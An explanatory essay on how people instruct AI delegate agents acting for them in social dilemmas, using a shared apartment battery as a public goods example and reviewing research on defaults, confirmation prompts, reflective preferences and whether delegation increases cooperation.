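# Standing policies, defaults and confirmation prompts: how people tell AI agents what they want in social dilemmas

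## What does an agent decide in a social dilemma, and how can it be instructed?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, called the principal. An agent in that role is called a delegate. Delegates already schedule household appliances and write code, and some of their actions affect people other than the principal. These effects matter most in a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the low-stakes example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Any one diner gains from this, but if every diner's assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

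How an agent should act in a social dilemma depends on what the person it acts for wants. Some people want to do their share, others want the best deal for themselves, and many will do their share if others do theirs. A person can state this preference once, in advance, as a standing policy that covers many later decisions, or can give a new instruction each time a decision comes up. Many people will leave the default setting unchanged. The agent's developer chooses which of these options to offer, and that choice may affect both what people ask for and how much effort it takes.

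### Four households and one battery

Suppose four households in an apartment building share a battery, and each has a delegate to manage its part. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same example, in which each tenant's AI must meet its user's needs without draining the common battery. Parts of this setup exist, at least as prototypes. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), a language model itself chooses and executes a home's appliance schedule. In the simulation in *Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), households, or software agents representing them, trade time slots on a shared energy source.

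Each evening every household has 20 units of stored energy to its name. A unit that it keeps is worth 1 to that household. A unit that it releases into the common reserve saves the building 1.6 in expensive peak-hour electricity, and the four households split the saving, so each of them gets 0.4. If $g_i$ is the number of units that household $i$ contributes, its payoff for the evening is

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

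This is a public goods game, an experiment in which players keep money or pay it into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The numbers come from *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), which studied students in Zurich. They are fairly standard; participants from six OECD countries in *The determinants of trust* also played in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6. If each household contributes either everything or nothing, the evening has five possible outcomes, depending on how many households contribute.

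| Households that contribute all 20 units | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each household that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A household always gets 12 more by holding back its 20 units than by contributing them, because it gets back only 0.4 for each unit it contributes, a loss of 0.6 per unit. If the other three households contribute, it gets 44 instead of 32; if none of them does, it gets 20 instead of 8. A delegate whose only aim is its own household's payoff will therefore contribute nothing, whatever the neighbours do. If all four households use such delegates, each gets 20 instead of the 32 it would get if they all contributed. Contributing is also risky, because contributors get more than the 20 they would have had without a reserve only if at least three households contribute.

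A second kind of game adds a target and a deadline. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the collective-risk dilemma in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. In it, a group pays into a common account over several rounds. If the account reaches a set sum, the members keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, they risk losing that too. According to *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a member who gives more makes her group more likely to succeed but takes home less. In the battery example, a storm might be ten days away. If the reserve does not reach a certain level by then, the building will probably lose power, and every household will lose the use of what it kept.

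Unlike on an ordinary evening, holding back is not always the best move here. Suppose a household still has 20 units on the last evening and a 90 percent chance of losing them if the building misses the target. If nobody closes the gap, it keeps 2 units on average, so it gains by closing the gap alone if that takes fewer than 18 units. But it would gain more if a neighbour closed the gap, and the neighbour can reason the same way. A delegate in this situation has to judge when to give as well as how much.

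A single number cannot express what many people want. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, define conditional cooperators as people who are willing to contribute more to a public good the more others contribute. They asked participants to fill in a 21-row table, stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other group members might make, from 0 to 20. A household that matched its neighbours exactly would enter 20 beside 20, 5 beside 5 and 0 beside 0. A settings page with a single box for a number cannot record this preference, because the amount the household wants to contribute depends on what its neighbours contribute.

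### Ways of instructing the delegate

People have usually instructed home energy systems through schedules, setpoints, operating modes, numerical weights or predefined rules, according to *Energy Vision-Language-Action* (Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues, 2026). Most designs relevant to the battery are variations on these.

The simplest instruction is a fixed standing policy, such as "contribute 20 units every evening". The household enters it once, and the delegate follows it without interpreting it or reacting to what others do. If two neighbours stop contributing, the household keeps giving 20 until somebody changes the settings. Meanwhile it earns 16 an evening, less than it would if the reserve did not exist. Some people would accept that outcome, but others never considered it when they chose the number.

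A conditional rule is a standing policy whose action depends on what others do or on the state of the world. "Contribute what the other three averaged yesterday" is an example that suits the conditional cooperator. It needs a starting value, which can matter more than the rule. If four delegates all follow this rule and open with 20, they will keep contributing 20 and earn 32 each per round, but if they open with 0, they will keep contributing 0 and earn 20 each.

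Conditional agents can also respond in opposite ways to what others give. Fernández Domingos and colleagues offered participants a reciprocal agent, which contributes when the others' total reaches a threshold, and a compensating agent, which contributes when the total is at or below it. "I'll help if they do" describes the first and "I'll help if it's needed" the second. Both are ordinary intentions, but when the others give less than the threshold, only the compensating agent contributes. In another version of the experiment, participants set five values themselves: an opening contribution, a threshold, and what to give when the others' total was above, equal to or below it.

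The household can instead give the delegate a goal and let it choose the number. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of instructing a machine to report die rolls for money. With explicit rules, participants had to enter a report for each of the six possible rolls. With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and they asked for cheating far more often than with explicit rules. A battery dial might run from "lowest cost for us" to "lowest cost for the building". The two ends are easy to work out from the payoff function, at 0 and 20 units respectively, but the manufacturer has to decide how many units a half-turn means, and the household will probably never see that decision.

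Written instructions raise the same problem in a less visible form. "Keep our costs down" could refer to the flat or to the building. A delegate that takes it to mean the flat will contribute nothing, so the household will benefit from its neighbours' contributions without having explicitly chosen to give zero. A written instruction can also contain a fixed number or a condition, so plain language is a way of entering any of these policies, not a separate kind of policy. The system's design can affect whether the household is able to check how its instruction was interpreted. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a language model only turns a request into parameters for a conventional optimiser from newer ones in which the model commits the schedule itself. A household could inspect the parameters before they take effect, if the interface shows them.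 When the model turns a sentence directly into a schedule, there may be no intermediate step to check.

A default is the setting that applies if the principal changes nothing. If the delegate's default contribution is 10 units and none of the four households in the building opens the settings, each contributes 10 and earns 26. The battery's log then has the same entry for a household that chose 10 after careful thought as for one that doesn't know the setting exists.

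With per-decision instructions, the delegate sends a message every evening and the household replies with a number. The household can consider what it knows that day, such as whether guests are coming, whether the night will be cold or what the neighbours gave yesterday. But it must answer 365 times a year, sometimes while annoyed with the neighbours. The design still needs a default, because on some evenings nobody will reply.

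The last design combines a standing policy with confirmation prompts, which ask the principal to approve or refuse a proposed action before the delegate takes it. The delegate normally contributes 20, but if the neighbours' average drops below, say, 5, it proposes an amount and waits for an answer. Software developers already work this way with coding agents. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes a tiered system in which some actions need the user's approval. Users can answer "Yes, don't ask again", which turns a single approval into a standing policy. Organisations can also distribute permission settings to all their developers, so the person working with the agent may not have written its policy. In the battery example, whoever sets the threshold strongly affects how often the household is prompted. If the designer had set it at 15 instead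 of 5, the same household would get many more prompts.

### Three standards of comparison

We can judge these designs by many standards, including how much energy they save. Three standards concern whether a delegate acts on its principal's wishes.

One standard is fidelity to reflective intention, which means doing what the principal (here, a household) would endorse after informed consideration, though the tests for this are in dispute. Fidelity can fail because the instruction may not express what the household would endorse, or because the agent may not carry out the instruction. Researchers can measure the second failure fairly directly. In their benchmark, Saad Saoud and colleagues held a home's measured condition fixed, changed only the stated objective, for instance from comfort to grid support, and compared a model's battery schedule with a reference schedule for that objective.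 They could make this comparison because their own program had generated the reference schedules. There is no such reference for what a household would want on reflection, and an agent can score perfectly on obedience while carrying out an instruction that the household would disown.

The number of inputs each method requires is a rough measure of the user's effort. The fixed policy takes one entry, the customisable agent of Fernández Domingos and colleagues takes five, the full contribution table takes 21, and the nightly message takes one reply per evening for as long as the household lives there. This count understates the work of a conditional rule, which the user has to think through before typing anything, and overstates the work of a prompt that takes one tap to answer.

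The designer's influence is how much the result changes when the designer changes something the principal did not ask about. One could measure it by giving half the delegates a default of 10 and the other half a default of 0, then comparing how much the two groups contribute. The same test works for the labels on a dial or the threshold for a prompt. Some influence is unavoidable, since a delegate has to do something on its first evening. The important questions are how much of the outcome this influence accounts for, and whether a principal who disagrees with the designer's choice can easily notice and change it.

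These standards can conflict. A nightly message gives the designer less influence over what the agent does than a default does, but it takes the user far more effort. A good default takes the user no effort and might match what most people want, but the designer would be responsible for that match.

### Why more cooperation is not evidence of fidelity

Cooperation is not on the list, even though it is by far the easiest thing to measure in a public goods game. People may contribute more under a design that doesn't bring out what they really want. To see why in the battery example, suppose we knew what each flat would endorse on reflection. Flat 1 wants to give 20 whatever happens, Flat 2 wants to match the average of the other three, Flat 3 wants to give nothing, and Flat 4 wants to give 10.

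| Design | Contributions of Flats 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total | Flats that get their wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each delegate follows its flat's wish | 20, 10, 0, 10 | 40 | all four |
| Default of 20, left untouched | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 1 and 2 |
| Default of 10, left untouched | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 2 and 4 |
| Default of 0, left untouched | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 and 3 |

Replacing the faithful design with a default of 20 doubles the total and overrides the wishes of two of the four flats. The three defaults produce totals of 80, 40 and 0, but they are equally unfaithful. A total of 40 can come from a building where everyone got their wish or from one where half did, and an observer who sees only the contributions cannot tell which.

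A defender of the cooperative default can reasonably reply that it leaves most of the households better off. If everyone contributes 20, each flat ends up with 32. Under the faithful design, Flats 1, 2 and 4 end up with 16, 26 and 26, and only Flat 3 does better, with 36. The households might well vote for the default if they saw these figures. But voting for an arrangement that binds all four differs from wanting to contribute a certain amount while the neighbours remain free to choose theirs, and users normally state only the second on a settings page. Part of the dispute is whether reflective intention should cover both.

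A low contribution may be a settled choice that more thought would not change. In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, about 30 percent of participants entered zero in all 21 rows, with no time limit and after passing a comprehension test. When all the participants were later asked to fill in a hypothetical table, their answers were almost identical to their first ones. They were students playing once and anonymously, so the result is weak evidence of how common the wish to contribute nothing is among neighbours.

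More cooperation could still mean that agents follow people's wishes more faithfully, for instance if people playing for themselves hold back only because they fear that others will take advantage of them, and regret it afterwards. The reason could equally be strategic. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats delegation as a form of commitment that stops people from changing course during the game. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what people want, separate from what they contribute. In the study by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, more groups reached their target when agents played for them, yet most participants said they would rather play themselves next time.

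## How can a reflective wish be told from a momentary one?

Suppose one of the four households sets its delegate at breakfast to share all 20 units every evening. That night the household sees in the log that two neighbours also gave 20 and the third gave nothing. The free-rider came out ahead, and the household now wants to stop sharing. The delegate has two conflicting instructions from the same people, twelve hours apart. The evening instruction is the better informed one if the household chose "always share" without picturing a neighbour who takes and never gives. It could also be a flash of temper that overrides a considered choice.

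Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for deciding which of two such wishes is really the person's own. Four of them could apply to a delegate, and they don't always favour the same instruction.

### Which desire does the household want to act on?

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires to do something from desires about one's own desires. The household has a first-order desire to share and another to stop. It has a second-order volition if it also wants a particular one of these desires to move it to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. According to course notes from Pomona College, a "wanton" can have the same conflict but has no preference about which desire he acts on.

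A delegate could ask the household whether it wants to base the decision on its annoyance with the neighbour. If the answer is "no, we're being petty", the breakfast policy is the reflective wish. If the answer is "yes, we don't want to be people who let others live off them", the reflective wish is to stop. If the household doesn't care either way, the question doesn't settle which wish is reflective.

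So the calmer hour has no built-in advantage here. The household answers in the evening, while it is still annoyed, and annoyed people tend to think their annoyance is justified. One could ask whether they endorse that attitude, but they would answer in the same mood.

### Agreement across ways of asking

A wish seems more solid if it stays the same when the choice is presented differently, and presentation can have a large effect. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed Cornell students the same pair of gambles drawn in two ways. One of the gambles was chosen by 25 percent when the drawing had two stages of chance, and by 43 percent when it had a single stage with the probabilities already multiplied out. Economists use people whose answers do not change, called consistent choosers, to separate preferences from the effects of a default.

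At breakfast the delegate could ask how many units the household wants to give, how many to keep, and what to do if one neighbour gives nothing. A household that answers 20, 0 and "still give 20" has considered the free-rider and decided to share anyway, which counts in favour of the policy. If its last answer is "then we stop", its evening wish matches what it said at breakfast, and the word "always" in the policy was a mistake.

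When a person's answers change with the wording of a question, a delegate could present both wordings together, as researchers have tried. Benjamin and colleagues describe two studies in which participants read about a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. With both, the share choosing the risky option fell between the shares for the separate wordings. James Druckman (2001) took the combined version as a measure of preferences unaffected by wording. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) concluded that if a person's decision changes with the wording, the data cannot show what that person prefers. Their caution seems right for a delegate, since an intermediate result for a group doesn't show what one household wants.

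### Showing people their own inconsistencies

One way to tell is to show people their own conflicting choices and let them reconsider. Benjamin and colleagues had 596 students make hypothetical choices about retirement investments in seven formats. A program then showed each student pairs of their answers that differed but should have matched according to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Students could change either answer or say that it made sense to choose differently. The program also showed them pairs that already matched, to see how often people change an answer merely because someone asks.

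The 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later revised only 1.9 percent of the matching pairs but 46.0 percent of the inconsistent ones. Over the two sessions, the rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

One principle in the experiment, which comes close to the battery case, requires people to make the same choice at a decision point whether they know they have reached it or are only planning for it. A household violates this principle if it plans at breakfast to share even with a free-rider, then stops sharing when it meets one. The delegate would show the household both instructions and ask whether the situations differ enough to justify different choices. By the end of the experiment, students violated the principle in at most 11 percent of possible cases, so many people would probably make their plans and actions consistent.

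Reconsidering did not remove every inconsistency, however. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had turned down a safe option to reach that choice, and the rate of this inconsistency was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Likewise, a household that gave up a sure 20 units to share might feel differently about free-riding from one whose landlord had enrolled it, and might still do so after thinking about it.

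When a person's choice conflicts with a rule they have accepted, the mistake can also lie in the rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them, which is a small act of delegation. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A over C. About 85 percent accepted such rules, while only about 10 percent accepted deliberately absurd rules that reversed them. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves and were shown where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. In 47 percent of these conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 percent they dropped the rule, and in 37 percent they left the conflict unresolved.

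If households behaved like this, a delegate that pointed out the clash between "always share" and "stop tonight" would often get no decision back. It also wouldn't learn much from the household's enthusiasm at breakfast. Participants who had wanted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

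More recent work suggests that the result depends a good deal on how the choices are presented. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd rules and made it easy to compare what the gambles would pay in the same circumstances. They also let participants revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Of the violations they could clearly classify, roughly 70 percent were intentional. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 participants. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence for only two of the six that people see violations as mistakes. The designer of the screen on which a household reconsiders its choices therefore has some influence over what it decides.

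All these experiments concern one person's gambles. None of their principles requires people to treat a generous neighbour and a free-rider alike, so if the household stops sharing, it contradicts only its own use of the word "always".

### Ratification or regret

The delegate could also ask the household afterwards whether it is glad of the choice, but the answer will depend heavily on what the neighbours did. Holding back would have left the household 12 better off either way, though it may only mind this if somebody free-rides. If all four share, it will probably feel content. One household could therefore regret the policy while another that wants the same thing approves of it.

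It would be fairer to ask whether the household would set the same policy again, knowing only what it knew at breakfast. If it answers "yes, but with an exception for free-riders", it is approving a different policy from the one it entered.

A wish to avoid regret can also be a reflective one. Herweg and colleagues used two gambles. The better one was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, but there was a 20 percent chance that it would pay nothing while the other paid €30. In an earlier experiment by Loomes and colleagues (1992), with payoffs a third as large in pounds, 42 percent of the 90 participants chose the worse gamble. Some people may prefer to give up a little money to avoid that disappointment. Similarly, a household that stops sharing because it hates being taken for a fool may have thought that decision through.

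### Is there an inner self for the tests to find?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to preference purification, the practice of treating choices that vary with context as errors and working out what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that it implicitly assumes an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, an assumption they consider problematic both as psychology and as philosophy.

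In the battery example, even a well-rested household that has read the log correctly and done the sums can't settle by good reasoning alone how much a neighbour's free-riding should reduce its willingness to share. If that willingness keeps changing with mood or with how the question is worded, there may be no correct number to find, in which case a test that produces one has helped to create it.

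Some of the evidence on revision fits this objection. In the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, students explained why they had revised inconsistent choices. In 45.7 percent of their answers, they said they had made a mistake at first, but in another 38.4 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers read this as students coming to understand their preferences better, though the questions could equally have given them new preferences.

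The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purified preferences need not exist inside anyone. On his view, which Benjamin and colleagues cite, they describe what matters most to the actual person, who can accept or dispute the description. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. A person's attitudes can fit together badly even if there is no inner agent who holds the right ones.

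These replies support a modest version of the tests. A household can see that "always share" and "stop tonight" conflict, but it can resolve the conflict by changing either instruction, so the delegate can't tell from coherence alone which one to obey. Infante and colleagues would rather make it easier for people to choose than try to satisfy their purified preferences. For the battery, that might mean a prominent button for changing the policy, though somebody must still decide whether the change takes effect at once or the next morning.

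### Does the earlier, calmer choice have authority?

The longest argument about this concerns advance directives, documents in which people state, while they are competent, what medical care they want if they later cannot decide. In *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and struck a visitor as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought others should respect it. He distinguished people's experiential interests, in how their lives feel, from their critical interests, in what makes a life good as a whole, and held that only the earlier Margo could judge her critical interests.

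The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death. One of her reasons was that Margo did not know, when she signed, what her life with dementia would be like. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing the outcome, and that overriding Margo's for this reason is paternalistic. That reply is fair for ordinary uncertainty but weaker if people err in a predictable direction. A slide presentation from the National Academies lists one such error, a tendency to overestimate how much illness harms well-being.

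Dresser also argues that the later Margo has different interests. According to The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia*, which cites Nancy Rhoden, following only those interests risks treating her as though she had never been competent. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) still favoured limits on what directives can control.

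Both of Dresser's reasons can apply to the household. By evening it may have learned that this neighbour will take without giving, or that being exploited bothers it more than it expected. It may also have a new interest, such as keeping the heating on for a sick relative. Dworkin's strongest consideration does not apply, because an annoyed household is still competent. A delegate therefore has a weaker case than a doctor for holding people to their earlier instruction, unless they asked in advance to be held to it.

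An error also matters less here than in medicine. If the delegate shares for one evening against the household's wish, the household loses 12, and if it holds back against that wish, each of the three neighbours loses 8. The delegate can follow the evening instruction and ask again the next day.

### Does reflection favour cooperation?

A cooperative setting may not match what people would want on reflection. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) reported that participants in an anonymous four-person game contributed more to a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. Their social heuristics hypothesis is that people bring cooperative habits from daily life, where cooperation is usually in their interest, and that deliberation lets them notice that it isn't in a one-off game. If so, a delegate that made people stop and think would reduce contributions.

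Other time-pressure experiments gave mixed results. Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen then proposed a joint replication, and the resulting *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered studies. Counting only participants who kept to the time limits, as the original analysis did, those who decided quickly gave 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. According to Medical Xpress (2017), time pressure had little or no effect when the analysis included participants who missed the limits.

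Excluding participants who decide too slowly can produce a gap like this even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half the participants always give 15 of their 20 units and decide fast, while the other half always give 5 and decide slowly. Randomly assigned groups will then average 10 with or without time pressure. If the researchers drop everyone who was too slow, the group under pressure averages 15. The other group is told to wait, which nearly anyone can do, so its average stays at 10. The difference is 25 percentage points, though nobody changed their contribution. The *Registered replication report* concluded that its results were consistent with this kind of selection bias and with no causal effect of time pressure.

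These experiments give little support to the idea that first impulses are especially cooperative, and none to the idea that reflection makes people more cooperative. They also differ considerably from the battery case, since participants waited a little before a single anonymous decision rather than thinking about how to treat neighbours over a winter. For now, a designer has no good reason to treat either the higher or the lower contribution as the considered one.

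### What would a deployed agent have to measure?

A usable test would record, before any conflict, what the household wants in specific cases as well as in general. If the household never said what it wants when one neighbour gives nothing, nobody can tell later whether it has changed its mind or is considering the case for the first time.

When a conflict comes up, the delegate needs to record what changed. It can check the log to see whether the household has learned something new about its neighbours, but only the household can report a new interest. Mood is harder to detect. One way is to ask the same question again a day or two later, when the facts are the same and the annoyance has had time to fade. If the household still wants to stop, mood is a less likely explanation.

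The screen that shows both instructions should make it equally easy to change the policy, withdraw the exception or leave both as they are. Its wording should not imply that the person made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues regretted telling students that they had chosen one option "but" chosen another elsewhere, and recommended "and" instead. The delegate should also occasionally show instructions that don't conflict, as the experiment did. If households change those nearly as often as the conflicting ones, they are reacting to the prompt rather than to a conflict.

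A developer would also want to know whether the revised answers last. In the same experiment, 68.1 percent of students' initial choices matched across the two sessions, compared with 72.2 percent of their reconsidered choices. The improvement is small, and many answers still differed after two rounds of careful questioning. For some households, the most accurate answer may be a range, such as "between 10 and 20 units".

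The students' sessions lasted about an hour, and Benjamin and colleagues considered the procedure too long and complicated to use directly for financial advice. But a manufacturer could run it with a sample of households and check how often each design leads the delegate to do what those households settle on. It would be quicker to ask one simple question whose first answers predict the reconsidered ones. The researchers looked for such a format, but none of the seven had this property, and students did not tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler formats.

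## Do people cooperate more through an agent than in person?

In experiments published between 2016 and 2019, three researchers in the United States found that people usually act more fairly or more cooperatively through an agent than in person. For example, a household might tell its delegate to give 20 units every evening when it would have given only 12 by hand. The delegate would be following its instruction exactly, but the household would be giving more because it had a delegate to instruct. However, people who design agents to negotiate for them often act less fairly or less cooperatively through those agents than in person, and researchers disagree about the reasons.

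### Making an offer

In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch gave 194 people 20 lottery tickets each and asked how many they would offer to a stranger, who was really a computer script. Everyone played two games. In the ultimatum game, if the stranger refuses the offer, neither side gets any tickets. In the impunity game, a refusal leaves only the stranger without tickets, so a purely selfish person would offer nothing. Some participants made their offers directly, while others entered the number beforehand as an instruction to a computer agent.

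Participants who instructed an agent offered 7.09 tickets on average, compared with 6.33 for those who acted directly. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). It did not vary detectably between the two games, so fear of being refused probably doesn't explain it. Personality made a difference more than three times as large. Participants whom a questionnaire classed as cooperators offered 8.01 tickets, and the rest offered 5.41.

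Participants also offered less to an agent that represented a person (6.29 tickets) than to a person directly (7.13). If the two effects are additive, they roughly cancel when both sides use agents, as in a building where all four households have a delegate.

The team's 2018 paper, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, also begins with an experiment on offers. It had 197 participants, and its averages, 7.22 and 6.39, were nearly identical to those in the other paper. The two papers probably describe mostly the same people, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

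### Refusing a bad deal

People who care about fairness may also turn down unfair offers. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017), 145 people were offered only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets in the same two games. One group decided when the offer arrived. The others stated in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, and gave these instructions to a computer agent or to someone they were told was another participant. People accepted 53 percent of the unfair offers when they decided directly, 37 percent through a computer agent and 38 percent through a human one, so the drop in acceptance doesn't depend on the agent being a machine.

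The 2018 paper's third experiment, with 300 participants, tested whether the effect depends on having an agent. One group programmed an agent, and another saw the offer and answered it directly. A third group had no agent but stated in advance whether they would accept each offer from 0 to 20 tickets, a procedure economists call the strategy method. This third group accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 percent for people with an agent and 60 percent for those who answered directly. At least in these games, deciding ahead of time seems to produce the whole effect, with no measurable contribution from the agent.

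| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers measured | Acting directly | Instructing a computer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 194 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.33 | 7.09 |
| 2017 | 145 | Unfair offers accepted | 53% | 37% |
| 2018, second experiment | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
| 2018, third experiment | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| 2018, fourth experiment | 96 | Negotiations that ended in agreement | 44% | 23% |

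People give more only in the first row; in the others they refuse more, which can leave everyone worse off. Someone who turns down 2 tickets in the ultimatum game loses those 2, and the other person loses 18. The equivalent in the battery example is a household that would rather stop sharing than put up with a free-rider.

In the negotiation experiment, participants sold a consignment of phones to a scripted buyer who made very low offers and barely improved them. Some trained an agent to negotiate for them by responding to 21 example offers. Their final demands averaged 484 of a possible 760 points, compared with 307 for people who negotiated directly, and they reached an agreement about half as often. Participants who failed to agree earned nothing, so they would have done better to accept even the buyer's sixth offer, which was worth 140 points.

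De Melo and colleagues argue that agents like these would benefit society in the long run, because fewer offers would end in refusal. But the people making offers would first have to learn that low ones no longer work. These experiments can't show whether they would, because a script made all the unfair offers and never adjusted them to what participants did.

### Leaving the air conditioning off

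The experiments closest to the battery use a simulated car. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied a dilemma between personal comfort and the environment. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first experiment had 96 American participants, who each played with three others without communicating. They chose whether to turn on the air conditioning each time the car stopped, ten times in all. Half made each choice in the moment, and half programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance.

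The people who programmed a vehicle left the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish they rated themselves. The researchers had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries, Gratch says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), which reports a total of 1,225 volunteers.

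The researchers think people cooperate more through an agent because they focus less on a selfish short-term reward when they decide in advance. A driver at a red light thinks about the heat, while someone programming a car the day before can also consider how the air conditioning harms everyone else. Pacific Standard reports that follow-up experiments with larger samples repeated the result and supported this explanation. However, the volunteers were sitting at computers and didn't have to endure a hot car. A household that wants its heating on a cold night may be much more tempted by the short-term reward, so the size of the effect could be quite different at home.

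In other follow-ups, the result held when participants could change their minds at any time, when the other players cooperated, when they competed, and when the dilemma was abstract and involved no cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance than among those who interacted directly. The 2019 paper also reports that personal experience influences how people program their machines, which suggests that a household that has already dealt with a free-rider may write a different policy from one that has just moved in.

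### Groups with a target to reach

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in the collective-risk dilemma. Participants played in groups of six, and each started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it. If everyone gives 2 units a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each member keeps 20.

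In one version, people chose among five ready-made agents before the game. Three always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), and two reacted to what the others gave. The researchers labelled the agents only with letters, so that no name would make one sound fairer. In another version, people configured an agent themselves. In a final version, three people played with three of these configured agents, which the researchers took from successful groups.

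| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (66.7%) |
| Six agents picked from a list | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that people configured | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

The rise from about two thirds to seven eighths is based on very few groups. If two more of the all-human groups had succeeded, their rate would have been 83 percent and the difference would have almost disappeared. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.36 for 8 of 12 against 13 of 15. If delegation had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this unlikely more than a third of the time. The p-value is about 0.60 for the configured agents and about 0.20 for both kinds of delegation combined.

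In an earlier experiment, Milinski and colleagues ran the same game at the same risk with ten human groups, and five succeeded. If those groups are included, 13 of 22 human groups succeeded, compared with 20 of 23 groups that delegated, and the p-value is just under 0.05. But because the added groups came from a different experiment, the comparison is no longer between similar people who differ only in whether they delegated. Even the study's own all-human groups came from an experiment the team had already published. The results are compatible with a substantial benefit from delegation and also with none.

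Among the ready-made agents, participants picked the reciprocal agent and the one that always gives 4 units more often than a model based on human play had predicted, and less often picked the one that gives nothing. Of the 48 people who configured their own agent, 31.3 percent made one that gave 2 units every round, 41 percent made a compensating agent, which helps if help is needed, and only 10.4 percent made a reciprocal agent, which helps if others do. The researchers consider most compensating strategies selfish, because people who follow them are happy to let others contribute and add only what is necessary.

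Delegation also made payoffs more unequal. Suppose, for example, that two people pick the agent that always gives 4 units a round, two pick the one that gives 2 and two pick the one that gives 0. The group collects 12 units a round and reaches 120 in the last one. The two who gave nothing keep 40 each, the middle two keep 20 each, and the most generous two keep nothing. If the most generous two had played by hand, they would probably have noticed by the fifth round that they were making up for what the others weren't giving, and they might have cut back.

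### Most people would rather play themselves

After the game, Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked participants whether they would use an agent if they played again and had the choice. Most said they would rather make their own decisions. Participants who had configured their agent were more likely to say they would use one again than those who had picked one from a list. The researchers conclude that people are reluctant to give up control, and that being able to customise an agent makes them trust it more.

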